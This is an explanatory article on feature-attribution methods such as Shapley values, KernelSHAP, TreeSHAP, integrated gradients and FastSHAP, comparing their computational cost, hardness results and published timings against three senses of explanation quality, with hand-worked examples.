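# The computational cost of Shapley-value and gradient explanations, and whether speed improves explanation quality

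## What Shapley and gradient attributions compute

A feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. For example, if a bank's model rates loan applications using income, age and existing debt, the attribution for one applicant would show how far each of these moved that applicant's rating up or down.

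The many methods for computing feature attributions differ greatly in how much computation they need. Shapley-value attributions, which come from game theory, average a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, so they usually require many runs of the model. Gradient attributions, which come from calculus, measure how sensitive the output is to each feature. Computing all of these sensitivities for a neural network takes about one backward pass, the same routine used to train it.

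Whether a faster explanation captures more or less than a slower one depends first on whether the two methods are meant to compute the same quantity. Shapley values and one popular gradient method give exactly the same scores for a narrow class of models, but not for neural networks in general.

### Coalitions, baselines and the Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in the early 1950s as a rule for dividing what a group of players earns together. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. Each employee's Shapley value is the average amount by which profit rises when that person joins, which can be calculated from the profit for every possible set of employees.

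In the machine-learning version, features take the place of employees. A coalition is a subset of features that count as present while the rest count as absent. The value function, v(S), gives the model's expected output for coalition S. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so the definition of the value function must specify what replaces the absent features, and this choice determines what "absent" means.

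The simplest way to represent absent features is to replace their values with those of a baseline, a single reference input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suggest a black image for object recognition and an all-zero vector for text. Other value functions average over a set of reference inputs, called background data. Chen and colleagues distinguish a marginal version, which draws the absent values from the data regardless of the present features, from a conditional version, which draws only values consistent with the present features.

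With a value function in hand, the Shapley value of feature i among n features is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The right-hand bracket is the marginal contribution of i: how much the output changes when i joins S. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. So there is a simpler way to read the formula. Shuffle the features, switch them from absent to present one at a time, write down how much the output changes when i's turn comes, and average over all possible shuffles.

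Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the output with every feature present and the output with every feature absent.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every coalition get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that makes no difference to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

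Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on this result when they proposed SHAP, now the name of both a family of methods and a widely used software package. They used the conditional value function, which they approximated by assuming that features are independent. The axioms determine a unique set of scores for a given v, but not which v to use. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that researchers had chosen v in many ways, and that the results differed enough to make the uniqueness theorem "meaningless" as a reason for preferring any one method.

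Changing only the baseline can change the attributions, even when every calculation is correct. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of f = x1·x2 at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), x1 already has its input value, so x2 gets the full credit of 1.

### Three gradient attributions

The plain gradient is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, each the rate at which the output changes as xᵢ changes and the other features stay fixed. It uses no baseline or coalitions. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used the gradient to make "saliency maps", which highlight the areas of an image that matter for a given class.

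Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) explains that this linearly estimates how setting the input to zero would change the output.

A straight-line estimate from a single point can be badly wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, even though x is the only input and increasing it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

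Their remedy was integrated gradients, which averages the derivative along the straight path from the baseline x′ to the input x and multiplies the average by the change in the feature:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the flat function, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average derivative is 1/2 and the change in x is 2, so the score is their product, 1, which equals the change in the function's output.

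Integrated gradients always sum to f(x) − f(x′). This property, known as completeness in the gradient literature, is the same requirement as efficiency for Shapley values. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. The small changes in output along the path add up to the total change, and the partial derivatives divide each small change among the features. The method needs a model with usable derivatives, which rules out ensembles of decision trees.

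### A function worked by hand

The function f = x1·x2 + x1 equals 8 at the input (2, 3) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), so a complete attribution must sum to 8.

The Shapley values depend on the output for each of the four coalitions. The output is 0 with neither feature present, f(2, 0) = 2 with only x1, f(0, 3) = 0 with only x2, and 8 with both. If x1 comes first, it adds 2 and x2 then adds 6. If x2 comes first, it adds 0 and x1 then adds 8. Averaging each feature's contributions over these two orderings gives 5 for x1 and 3 for x2.

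Integrated gradients uses the partial derivatives, x2 + 1 and x1. Along the path (2α, 3α) they become 3α + 1 and 2α, which average 2.5 and 1. Multiplying these averages by the changes in the inputs, 2 and 3, gives 5 and 3 again.

The plain gradient at (2, 3) is (4, 2). Gradient times input is (8, 6), which sums to 14. The excess of 6 is the product x1·x2, which this method counts twice, once for each feature.

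The same double counting occurs outside machine learning. Sun and Sundararajan (2011) give an example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* of a firm whose spending on an imported good is the amount bought times the price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the rate from 1 to 1.5. Multiplying each change by the derivative at the final values attributes 18 to the amount, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the rate, a total of 130.5, although spending rose by only 86.

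Their paper also explains why Shapley values and integrated gradients agreed above. The two methods match at every input and baseline exactly when the function is the sum of a multilinear function, in which no term contains a variable to a higher power than one, and an additively separable function, which is a sum of functions of single variables. The function x1·x2 + x1 is multilinear. When the value function uses a single baseline, integrated gradients give the exact Shapley values for any model of this form.

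### Where the targets differ

The attributions no longer agree if one variable is squared. An example is f = x1²·x2 at (1, 1), again with baseline (0, 0), where a complete attribution sums to 1.

| Method | x1·x2 + x1 at (2, 3) | Sum | x1²·x2 at (1, 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | (5, 3) | 8 | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | (5, 3) | 8 | (2/3, 1/3) | 1 |
| Plain gradient | (4, 2) | 6 | (2, 1) | 3 |
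| Gradient times input | (8, 6) | 14 | (2, 1) | 3 |

Shapley values split the credit for x1²·x2 evenly between the two features because the output stays at zero until both are present. The calculation uses the function only at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where x1²·x2 equals x1·x2, so more computation would not reveal the square. Integrated gradients uses the points between (0, 0) and (1, 1). Along the path (α, α), the derivatives with respect to x1 and x2 are 2α² and α², which average 2/3 and 1/3, so x1 gets twice as much credit for entering the product twice.

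Sundararajan and Najmi describe the difference between Shapley values and integrated gradients geometrically. The baseline and the input are opposite corners of a box with one dimension per feature. The Shapley value averages over all the paths from baseline to input that follow the box's edges, changing one feature completely before starting on the next. Integrated gradients follows the diagonal. For smooth functions, splitting each feature's change into many small steps and treating each step as a separate player makes the Shapley values converge to integrated gradients.

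Shapley values and integrated gradients differ modestly for (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1) with a zero baseline, where the Shapley values are 170 and 46 and integrated gradients gives 180 and 36. They differ much more for the smaller of x1 and x2 at (1, 3), where integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x1, the variable that sets the minimum, while the Shapley values are 1/2 each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, called a preference between these last two results somewhat subjective.

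Axioms clarify how the two methods differ, but the user still has to choose between them. Sundararajan and Najmi separate the methods with one axiom each. Integrated gradients satisfies proportionality, which means that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, credit is proportional to the feature values. This explains the 5 to 1 ratio of 180 to 36. The baseline Shapley value satisfies demand monotonicity, which means that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its score. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims made for integrated gradients in 2017. They supply four new sets of axioms that do single the method out within a class of attribution methods.

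The two methods also run the model on different inputs. For an image with a black baseline, integrated gradients uses dimmed copies of the image, whereas the Shapley calculation uses mixtures of original and black pixels, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

The plain gradient is further from both. Ancona et al. (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call it a local attribution because it describes the effect of a tiny change around the input. A global attribution instead describes a feature's contribution relative to a baseline. Their example is a forecast of capital in ten years, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, with $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second. The local attribution is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar would return more in the second investment. The global attribution against a zero baseline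 is $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the final capital comes from the first. The two attributions rank the investments in opposite orders, even though the model is linear.

A user who replaces Shapley values with plain gradients to save time gets a measure of something different. Whether the gradient is a worse choice depends on what the user wants to know. An investor deciding where to put one more dollar is better off with the gradient, because it measures the effect of a small change in each input.

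### Three meanings of quality

"Better explanation" can mean at least three things, and arguments about speed tend to slide between them.

The narrowest sense of explanation quality is low estimation error, meaning a small difference between an approximate Shapley value and the exact one for the same value function. Chen and colleagues separate the choice of how to remove features from the choice of how to estimate the resulting Shapley values, and estimation error concerns only the second. Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what drives the model's output. Usefulness is how much an explanation improves a person's understanding or decisions.

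An attribution can be unfaithful even when it has no estimation error. Sundararajan and Najmi construct a case with two features, x and y, and a model that computes y². The data consists almost entirely of the points (1, 1) and (1, 2) in equal numbers, with a very rare third point, (5, 5), which is the input to explain. Under the conditional value function, the output with no features known is the average, about 2.5. Knowing either x = 5 or y = 5 identifies the rare point and raises the expected output to 25. Each feature therefore gets half of the increase, so x receives a score of about 11.25 even though the model does not use it.

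They found the same thing with real data. In a linear model of diabetes progression, seven of the ten features had no effect on the prediction, yet conditional Shapley values gave them non-zero scores, while baseline Shapley values gave them zero. An auditor using conditional Shapley values to check that a model ignores a protected characteristic could therefore reach the wrong conclusion, and estimating the values more precisely would not correct it. Sarpong and Commey describe an argument from risk management that the alternative to the conditional value function is worse when features are strongly correlated, because it evaluates the model on combinations that never occur. That is a reasonable concern about which value function to choose, but it is unrelated to how accurately the values are computed.

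A faithful explanation is not always useful. A rejected loan applicant may correctly learn that age weighed heavily in the decision, but can do nothing about it. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on every feature the applicant cannot change, so that only changeable features, such as education, receive attribution. The applicant can then act on the explanation, and the model and the amount of computation stay the same.

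A person's approval does not show that an attribution is faithful. Ancona and colleagues warn that people tend to favour explanations that match their expectations over ones that may reflect the network more closely. A strange-looking attribution might come from a bad method or from a good method applied to a bad model, and it is hard to tell which by looking. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, they found that the model used the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, a fault that a more sensible-looking attribution would have hidden.

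How useful an attribution is also depends on the reader. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, the same researchers noticed that several atoms had identical scores despite having different neighbours. A chemist would have learned little from those scores about which part of the molecule mattered, but the researchers used them to find a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

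## How many model evaluations each method needs

Model evaluations are a convenient unit for measuring the computation an explanation needs, because the count does not depend on how fast the model or the computer is. One evaluation is one run of the model on one input. A common Shapley estimator with typical settings needs over 200,000 evaluations to explain one prediction of a model with 100 features, while computing the gradient takes the equivalent of at most about five. Much of that gap comes from the background data, which would also add computation to a gradient method that used it.

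### Exact and sampled Shapley values

A model with d features has 2ᵈ coalitions, because each feature can be present or absent. Once every coalition has a value, the Shapley formula gives all d scores without running the model again. Ten features give 1,024 coalitions, 20 give about a million, and 100 give about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

With B background rows, the marginal value function runs the model B times for each coalition, so exact Shapley values take about 2ᵈ × B evaluations. By default, the statistics package *kernelshap* computes exact values for up to eight features and uses 200 background rows, so explaining one prediction with eight features takes about 51,000 evaluations.

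Going through every ordering of the features takes even more model evaluations. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*, which lists the computation required by the library's attribution methods, gives d × d! evaluations per input for d features. For ten features, that is about 36 million evaluations, compared with 1,024 coalitions, because many orderings pass through the same coalitions.

Permutation sampling averages over a random sample of feature orderings instead of all of them. With d features, each ordering takes about d evaluations per background row, because the method reruns the model each time it adds a feature. Each ordering gives one marginal contribution for every feature.

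The error of the average shrinks as one over the square root of the number of orderings. If a feature's marginal contribution has a standard deviation of 0.2 across orderings, 100 orderings give a standard error of 0.02, and halving that takes 400 orderings. With 100 features and 100 background rows, 100 orderings require 1 million evaluations and 400 require 4 million. Drawing one random row for each ordering would divide both counts by 100, but the choice of row would add sampling noise.

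KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced along with SHAP, samples coalitions and fits a weighted linear regression to them. Each coalition is one data point, with d binary inputs marking which features are present and the coalition's value as the target. The weights favour very small and very large coalitions. If the regression included all 2ᵈ coalitions, its coefficients would be the exact Shapley values.

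The documentation of the SHAP package gives a default of 2d + 2,048 sampled coalitions, as does Seldon's *KernelSHAP* page. With 11 features or fewer, this is enough to cover every coalition. With 100 features it is 2,248, and the model must run on each coalition once per background row. For 100 rows, the total is

(200 + 2,048) × 100 = 224,800

model evaluations for a single prediction. Explaining 1,000 predictions would take about 225 million. The documentation describes the setting as the number of times to re-evaluate the model, which is easy to misread, since each of these "re-evaluations" covers the whole background set.

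For larger problems, the same documentation suggests replacing the background set with a few cluster centres or a single reference input. Ten centres would reduce the count to 22,480, and one reference input would reduce it to 2,248. However, this changes the value function, so the result estimates a different set of Shapley values.

### Why one backward pass gives every derivative

A simple way to estimate a model's sensitivity to each of 100 features is to nudge each feature separately and rerun the model, which takes 101 evaluations. Reverse-mode differentiation, the general form of the backpropagation used to train neural networks, obtains all 100 sensitivities with only as much computation as a few evaluations.

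The method relies on the fact that a computer calculates a function as a sequence of simple steps. For f = x1·x2 + x1 at (2, 3), the program might first compute a = x1·x2 = 6 and then f = a + x1 = 8. The backward pass goes through these steps in reverse and works out how fast f changes with each quantity:

- f changes at a rate of 1 with a, because the last step simply adds a.
- x2 affects f only through a, which changes at a rate of x1 = 2 with x2. The derivative is 1 × 2 = 2.
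- x1 affects f through a, at a rate of 1 × 3, and also directly, at a rate of 1. The derivative is 3 + 1 = 4.

This calculation uses the rate for a twice but computes it only once. In a deep network, every input affects the output through the same later layers, so reusing results this way saves a great deal of computation. Each step of the original program adds a limited amount of work to the backward pass, however many features the model has. Kakade and Lee (2018) explain in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs* that forward-mode differentiation, which carries the derivatives for each input through the program from start to finish, takes d times as much computation.

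Baur and Strassen proved in 1983 that a program made of additions and multiplications can compute its output and all its partial derivatives in at most five times the time needed for the output alone. Bolte, Boustany and colleagues extended this bound to programs with ReLU units, which have no derivative at zero, in *On the Complexity of Nonsmooth Automatic Differentiation* (2023). The factor is often smaller in practice, typically two to three according to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015). Computing the derivatives takes more memory, however, because the backward pass needs the intermediate values from the forward pass.

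These figures are for explaining one output. Gradient explanations for every score of a 1,000-class classifier take 1,000 backward passes, whereas each model evaluation in KernelSHAP returns all 1,000 scores. The gradient's advantage is therefore much smaller when a user wants every class explained.

Integrated gradients needs a forward and a backward pass at each step along its path. Together, the two passes take at most five times the work of one model evaluation, so 50 steps with one baseline take at most the work of 250 evaluations. Averaging over 100 baselines would raise this limit to 25,000.

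| Method | Cost formula | Cost for 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values, 100 background rows | 2ᵈ × B | about 1.3 × 10³² |
| Permutation sampling, 100 orderings, 100 rows | orderings × d × B | about 1,000,000 |
| KernelSHAP default, 100 rows | (2d + 2,048) × B | 224,800 |
| KernelSHAP default, one baseline | 2d + 2,048 | 2,248 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps, 100 baselines | up to 5 × steps × B | up to 25,000 |
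| Integrated gradients, 50 steps, one baseline | up to 5 × steps | up to 250 |
| Plain gradient | up to 5 | up to 5 |

The ratio of 224,800 to 5 compares a method that averages over 100 reference inputs with one that uses none. If KernelSHAP and integrated gradients use the same references, KernelSHAP at its default setting needs only about nine times as much computation as the 50-step limit for integrated gradients. The rest of the difference comes from the number of references and from using a plain gradient instead of integrated gradients.

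### Hybrids that use backward passes

DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP use backward passes to approximate Shapley values for neural networks. They need much less computation than KernelSHAP when the background set is large.

DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity on the input with its activity on a baseline. DeepLIFT sends credit backwards through the network much as backpropagation does, except that at each nonlinear unit it replaces the derivative with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. DeepSHAP averages the scores over a set of baselines, so 100 background rows take roughly 100 forward and backward passes.

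The scores can differ from Shapley values even for a single unit. Take f = ReLU(x1 − x2) at (2, 1) with baseline (0, 0). Both the input and the output of the ReLU rise from 0 to 1, so the ratio of their changes is 1, and DeepLIFT gives 2 to x1 and −1 to x2. The Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5, because x2 lowers the output by 1 when added after x1 but has no effect when added first. Using more baselines would not remove this kind of error, which comes from the rule for passing credit through the unit.

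GradientSHAP is closer to integrated gradients. As Captum describes it, it adds a little random noise to the input, draws a random baseline, picks a random point between the two, and multiplies the gradient there by the difference between input and baseline. It averages the results over many draws. Fifty draws take 50 forward and backward passes, whether the background set has ten rows or 10,000. Apart from the effect of the added noise, more draws bring the scores closer to integrated gradients averaged over baselines. Those averages equal the marginal Shapley values only for a narrow class of models.

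### How TreeSHAP avoids listing coalitions

KernelSHAP and permutation sampling treat the model as a black box. An algorithm that uses the model's internal structure may not need to evaluate coalitions one at a time. The best-known example is TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) describe in *Explainable AI for Trees*.

A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests, such as whether income is above some threshold, until the input reaches a leaf, which holds a prediction. When a test involves an absent feature, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights each by the share of the training data that took that branch.

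Suppose an input must pass a test on x1 and then a test on x2 to reach a leaf with the value 8. Half of the training data passes each test, and all other leaves have the value 0. For an input that passes both tests, the expected output is 8 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 2 with neither feature present, 4 with either one and 8 with both, so each feature gets a Shapley value of 3. If the model has 98 other features that do not appear in this tree, adding them to a coalition does not change the expected output. Their Shapley values are therefore zero, and only four coalitions need to be evaluated instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

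A path through a deep tree may still involve many features. The weights in the Shapley formula depend only on the size of a coalition, so TreeSHAP keeps one running total for each size as it moves down the tree. Each total records the weighted share of coalitions of that size that reach the current point. A path with ten features needs 11 totals instead of 1,024 coalitions. At each leaf, the algorithm removes one feature at a time from these totals to find that feature's score, then adds up the scores over all leaves and trees.

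TreeSHAP's running time grows as T × L × D² for T trees with at most L leaves and a maximum depth of D. Explaining one prediction from an ensemble of 1,000 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6 takes on the order of 2.3 million basic operations. The total number of features hardly affects the running time. KernelSHAP would perform more than a billion split tests if it ran the same ensemble 224,800 times.

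But *QuadraSHAP* (2026) includes benchmarks on text-classification ensembles with depths of up to 100, and at depth 100, D² is 10,000 instead of 36. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) removes this dependence on depth in practice. It lets every other feature join the coalition with probability p and computes the average marginal contribution. For a tree, this average is a polynomial in p, and averaging it over all p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value.

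They compute that average from eight fixed values of p. The result is mathematically exact when no path involves more than 16 different features. In their tests on deeper trees, the error was too small to matter in single-precision arithmetic. The developers of XGBoost, a popular library for tree ensembles, have merged the method into their code.

TreeSHAP is fast partly because its value function weights each branch by its share of the training data and so needs no background rows. Wettenstein and colleagues note that with this weighting, two trees that compute the same function can receive different explanations. Lundberg and colleagues also give a version that uses background rows and assumes independent features. Its running time grows as T × B × L.

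Model designers can also choose a structure that makes Shapley values quick to compute. In a generalised additive model, which sums a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) introduces networks built from small modules that usually take two to four inputs each, so each module has few coalitions to list. The shallow networks return exact Shapley values along with the prediction.

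### Which models allow exact computation

A problem is tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The number of coalitions, 2ᵈ, grows faster than any such power, but Shapley values may still be tractable because an algorithm like TreeSHAP can avoid listing the coalitions. To show that such a shortcut is unlikely to exist, researchers prove that it would also solve other problems that appear to have no fast solution.

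The usual comparison is with #P (pronounced "sharp P"), a class of counting problems. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, for example, can be split into two groups with equal sums, since 1 + 4 = 2 + 3. Deciding whether a list of numbers has such a split is a problem in the better-known class NP. Counting the splits is a problem in #P, and it is at least as hard because the count also shows whether any exist. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in #P. Most researchers think such an algorithm is very unlikely to exist.

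*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) studies the conditional value function. It proves that when features are independent and take finitely many values, computing the Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output, up to polynomial factors. One direction follows from efficiency, the property that the scores sum to the prediction minus the average output. Subtracting that sum from the prediction therefore gives the average.

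The other direction, like TreeSHAP, uses the fact that the Shapley formula weights coalitions only by size. The formula therefore depends only on d + 1 numbers, the sums of the coalition values at each size. Van den Broeck and colleagues compute the model's average output under d + 1 different settings of the feature probabilities. Each average gives one linear equation in the unknown sums, and solving the equations gives the Shapley values.

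Shapley values are tractable for linear regression and decision trees because the average output of these models is easy to compute. They are also tractable for tree ensembles that add up their trees' outputs. For logistic regression, a linear model that converts its weighted sum into a probability, computing Shapley values is #P-hard even if every combination of yes/no features is equally likely. It is also #P-hard for neural networks with sigmoid units, since a single sigmoid unit is a logistic regression.

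The result for logistic regression holds only for explanations of the predicted probability. The model's log-odds are a weighted sum of the features, and the Shapley values of a weighted sum are easy to compute when the features are independent. A user who accepts explanations in log-odds can therefore avoid the problem.

Conditional Shapley values are much harder to compute without the assumption that features are independent. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that computing them is #P-hard when the probabilities come directly from a data set, even for a model that just returns one of its features. TreeSHAP is exact only for its own value function, and they concluded that no correction could make it compute exact conditional Shapley values in polynomial time unless #P-hard problems can be solved that fast.

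*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares the conditional, marginal and single-baseline versions, and calls the marginal version "interventional". The table combines these results with those of Van den Broeck and colleagues for probabilities taken from a data set. "Hard" means that a polynomial-time algorithm would disprove a widely held conjecture.

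| Model | Single baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, tree ensembles for regression | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Hard |
| Tree ensembles that classify by voting | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Neural networks with sigmoid units | Hard | Hard | Hard |

A regression ensemble adds its trees' outputs, so by linearity an algorithm can explain each tree separately and add the scores. A classification ensemble that votes outputs only the winning class. Marzouk and colleagues show that such a vote can encode a logic puzzle in which each tree checks one condition and the vote succeeds only if every condition holds. Deciding whether a certain feature has a positive Shapley value then amounts to deciding whether the puzzle has a solution. As with logistic regression, explaining a summed score before the final decision avoids this difficulty.

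Computing Shapley values for neural networks is hard even with a single baseline. The proof uses weighted voting. If two parties have five votes each, a third has one, and a motion needs ten, the third party can never change the result. Deciding whether a party is powerless is hard in general, and a network can approximate the voting rule closely enough that we could determine this from the party's Shapley value. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) shows that the computation becomes tractable for binarised networks if their width and sparsity are fixed, but that limiting their depth does not help.

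### Whether approximation escapes the hardness

Most users would accept a good approximation. In *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) studied rules such as "approve if income is high and debt is low, or if the applicant owns a home and has a job". They proved that, under widely believed assumptions, no polynomial-time randomised method can guarantee a small relative error in the SHAP scores for every such rule. This holds even if each condition combines at most two features, none negated, and all inputs are equally likely. Deciding which of two features has the higher score is also intractable in general.

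This is compatible with the steady convergence of permutation sampling, because the two results concern different kinds of error. If a model's output lies between 0 and 1, a standard bound on sample averages shows that about 74,000 random orderings are enough to put one feature's estimate within 0.01 of its Shapley value with 95% confidence. With one random background row per ordering, this takes about 148,000 evaluations, however many features the model has. But if the true score is one billionth, an estimate of zero is within 0.01 of it and still has a relative error of 100%. The theorem rules out guaranteeing a small relative error for such tiny scores, which few users would care about. Its result on rankings matters more, because people often read attributions as a ranking, and features with nearly equal scores are common.

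Hardness theorems also describe the worst case in a class of models. The proof for logistic regression encodes a number-partitioning problem in the model's weights, which is hard only when the numbers have many digits. If a model has yes/no features and its weights are rounded to a few decimal places, a program can tabulate every possible weighted sum and compute the average output exactly. Many fitted models may therefore be easier to explain than the worst case, but the theorems can't be used to tell which ones.

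### From evaluation counts to waiting time

Two methods with the same evaluation count can take very different amounts of time. KernelSHAP's evaluations do not depend on one another, so a graphics processor can run them in large batches. In batches of 1,024, the 224,800 evaluations become 220 runs. The points along an integrated-gradients path can also run in parallel, but each backward pass can start only after its forward pass, and the memory it needs may force smaller batches. How much batching speeds up each method depends on the model and the hardware.

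Formulas for how running time grows also leave out constant factors and rounding error. The running time of Linear TreeSHAP, an earlier algorithm, grows more slowly with tree depth than TreeSHAP's, but Wettenstein and colleagues report that it is numerically unstable. Their own method benefits from always using eight points, because processors can carry out the same operation on several numbers at once.

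For a decision tree with correlated features, marginal Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time, but exact conditional ones are intractable. That is a good practical reason to compute the marginal values, but it isn't evidence that they suit the user's question better.

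## Measured running times

In published timings, Shapley methods have taken between 1.3 and nearly 1,200 times as long as integrated gradients. Both extremes come from image classifiers, so the type of data explains little of this range. The range depends more on which methods researchers compare, how many samples or path steps they allow, and how efficiently their software uses the hardware.

### FastSHAP's one-pass explainer

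*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reported the largest gap in running time and proposed a way to close it. FastSHAP is an amortised explainer, a second neural network that takes an input and outputs estimated Shapley values for all its features in one forward pass. Training this network takes a lot of computation, but each explanation then takes very little.

The obvious way to train such a network is to show it many exact Shapley values, which would take too long to compute. FastSHAP instead uses the regression behind KernelSHAP. For a given input, KernelSHAP looks for scores φᵢ that minimise the weighted average over coalitions of

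[ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ ]²

where the sum runs over the features in S and ∅ is the empty coalition. The scores must also add up to the total change in output. For the function x1·x2 + x1 at (2, 3), the Shapley values are 5 and 3. The coalition with only x1 has the value 2, and the one with only x2 has the value 0, so both squared errors are 9 and the total is 18. Scores of 6 and 2 also add up to 8, but their squared errors are 16 and 4, a total of 20. No other pair that adds up to 8 does better than 18.

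KernelSHAP solves this problem from scratch for every input. FastSHAP instead trains a network to output the scores, using the squared error averaged over training inputs, classes and coalitions. Each training step draws some inputs and coalitions, computes the coalitions' values, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. Training requires no exact Shapley values, but a flexible enough network that fully minimised the error would output them.

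Real training doesn't reach that point, so the scores may not add up correctly. If two features' scores sum to 7 instead of 8, FastSHAP can add 0.5 to each. Jethani and colleagues proved that this correction never moves the scores further from the exact values. They used it for tabular data but not for images.

They also needed a quicker way to compute v(S) than averaging over background data, so they trained a surrogate network to reproduce the original model's predictions when parts of the input are masked. The surrogate runs once per coalition and approximates the conditional value function.

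On three tabular data sets, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations to match the accuracy of a single FastSHAP pass, and the best sampling method needed 200 to 500. FastSHAP's error is fixed once training ends, but sampling can continue until the error is as small as the user wants.

### Times and quality scores for 1,000 images

The image tests used a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer classifier, and divided each image into 196 patches. One data set was CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Besides integrated gradients, the comparison included GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to produce a coarse heat map, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

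The researchers scored the attributions by removing the highest-scoring patches first and recording how often a test network still chose the original class. A low value for this exclusion score means the predictions changed quickly. For the inclusion score, they added the highest-scoring patches first, so higher is better. The times below are for CIFAR-10 on one V100 graphics processor.

| Method | Minutes for 1,000 images | Exclusion score | Inclusion score |
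|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| GradCAM | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| DeepSHAP | 5.39 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP, absent patches set to zero | 453.69 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| KernelSHAP with the surrogate | 460.10 | 0.54 | 0.86 |

KernelSHAP took about 500 times as long as integrated gradients but did better on only one of the two scores, inclusion and exclusion. Switching KernelSHAP to the surrogate improved both scores and barely changed the running time, so the gain came from the different value function, not more computation. FastSHAP used the same surrogate and took less than a ten-thousandth of the time that KernelSHAP took with it, with a better exclusion score but a worse inclusion score.

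The test network learned from randomly masked images, much as the surrogate did. This similarity may have favoured the two methods that used the surrogate. The scores also do not measure estimation error, because computing exact Shapley values for 196 patches was not feasible.

Some of the 500-fold gap comes from software. With 196 features, KernelSHAP uses 2,440 coalitions by default, so it took about 11 milliseconds per coalition. FastSHAP's explainer, a slightly modified ResNet-50, took about 2.4 milliseconds per image on the same processor. KernelSHAP therefore probably spent much of its time preparing masked images and fitting regressions, or ran the classifier in inefficient batches. On the second data set, Imagenette, KernelSHAP took 1,089.50 minutes for the same number of images at the same resolution, which is 1,184 times as long as integrated gradients. The number of evaluations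 does not explain why KernelSHAP's running time more than doubled between the two data sets.

KernelSHAP also explained all ten classes at once, so the gap would shrink to about 50-fold for a user who wanted all ten.

### How many explanations repay the training

FastSHAP's 0.04 minutes leaves out 693.57 minutes of training. The number of images needed to repay this is the training time divided by the time saved per image. Against KernelSHAP, it is

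693.57 / (0.45369 − 0.00004) ≈ 1,530 images.

FastSHAP takes 0.00087 minutes less per image than integrated gradients, so it has to explain about 800,000 images, 13 times the whole of CIFAR-10, before the time saved makes up for its training time. It has to explain about 130,000 images to make up that time compared with DeepSHAP, and about 2 million compared with GradCAM.

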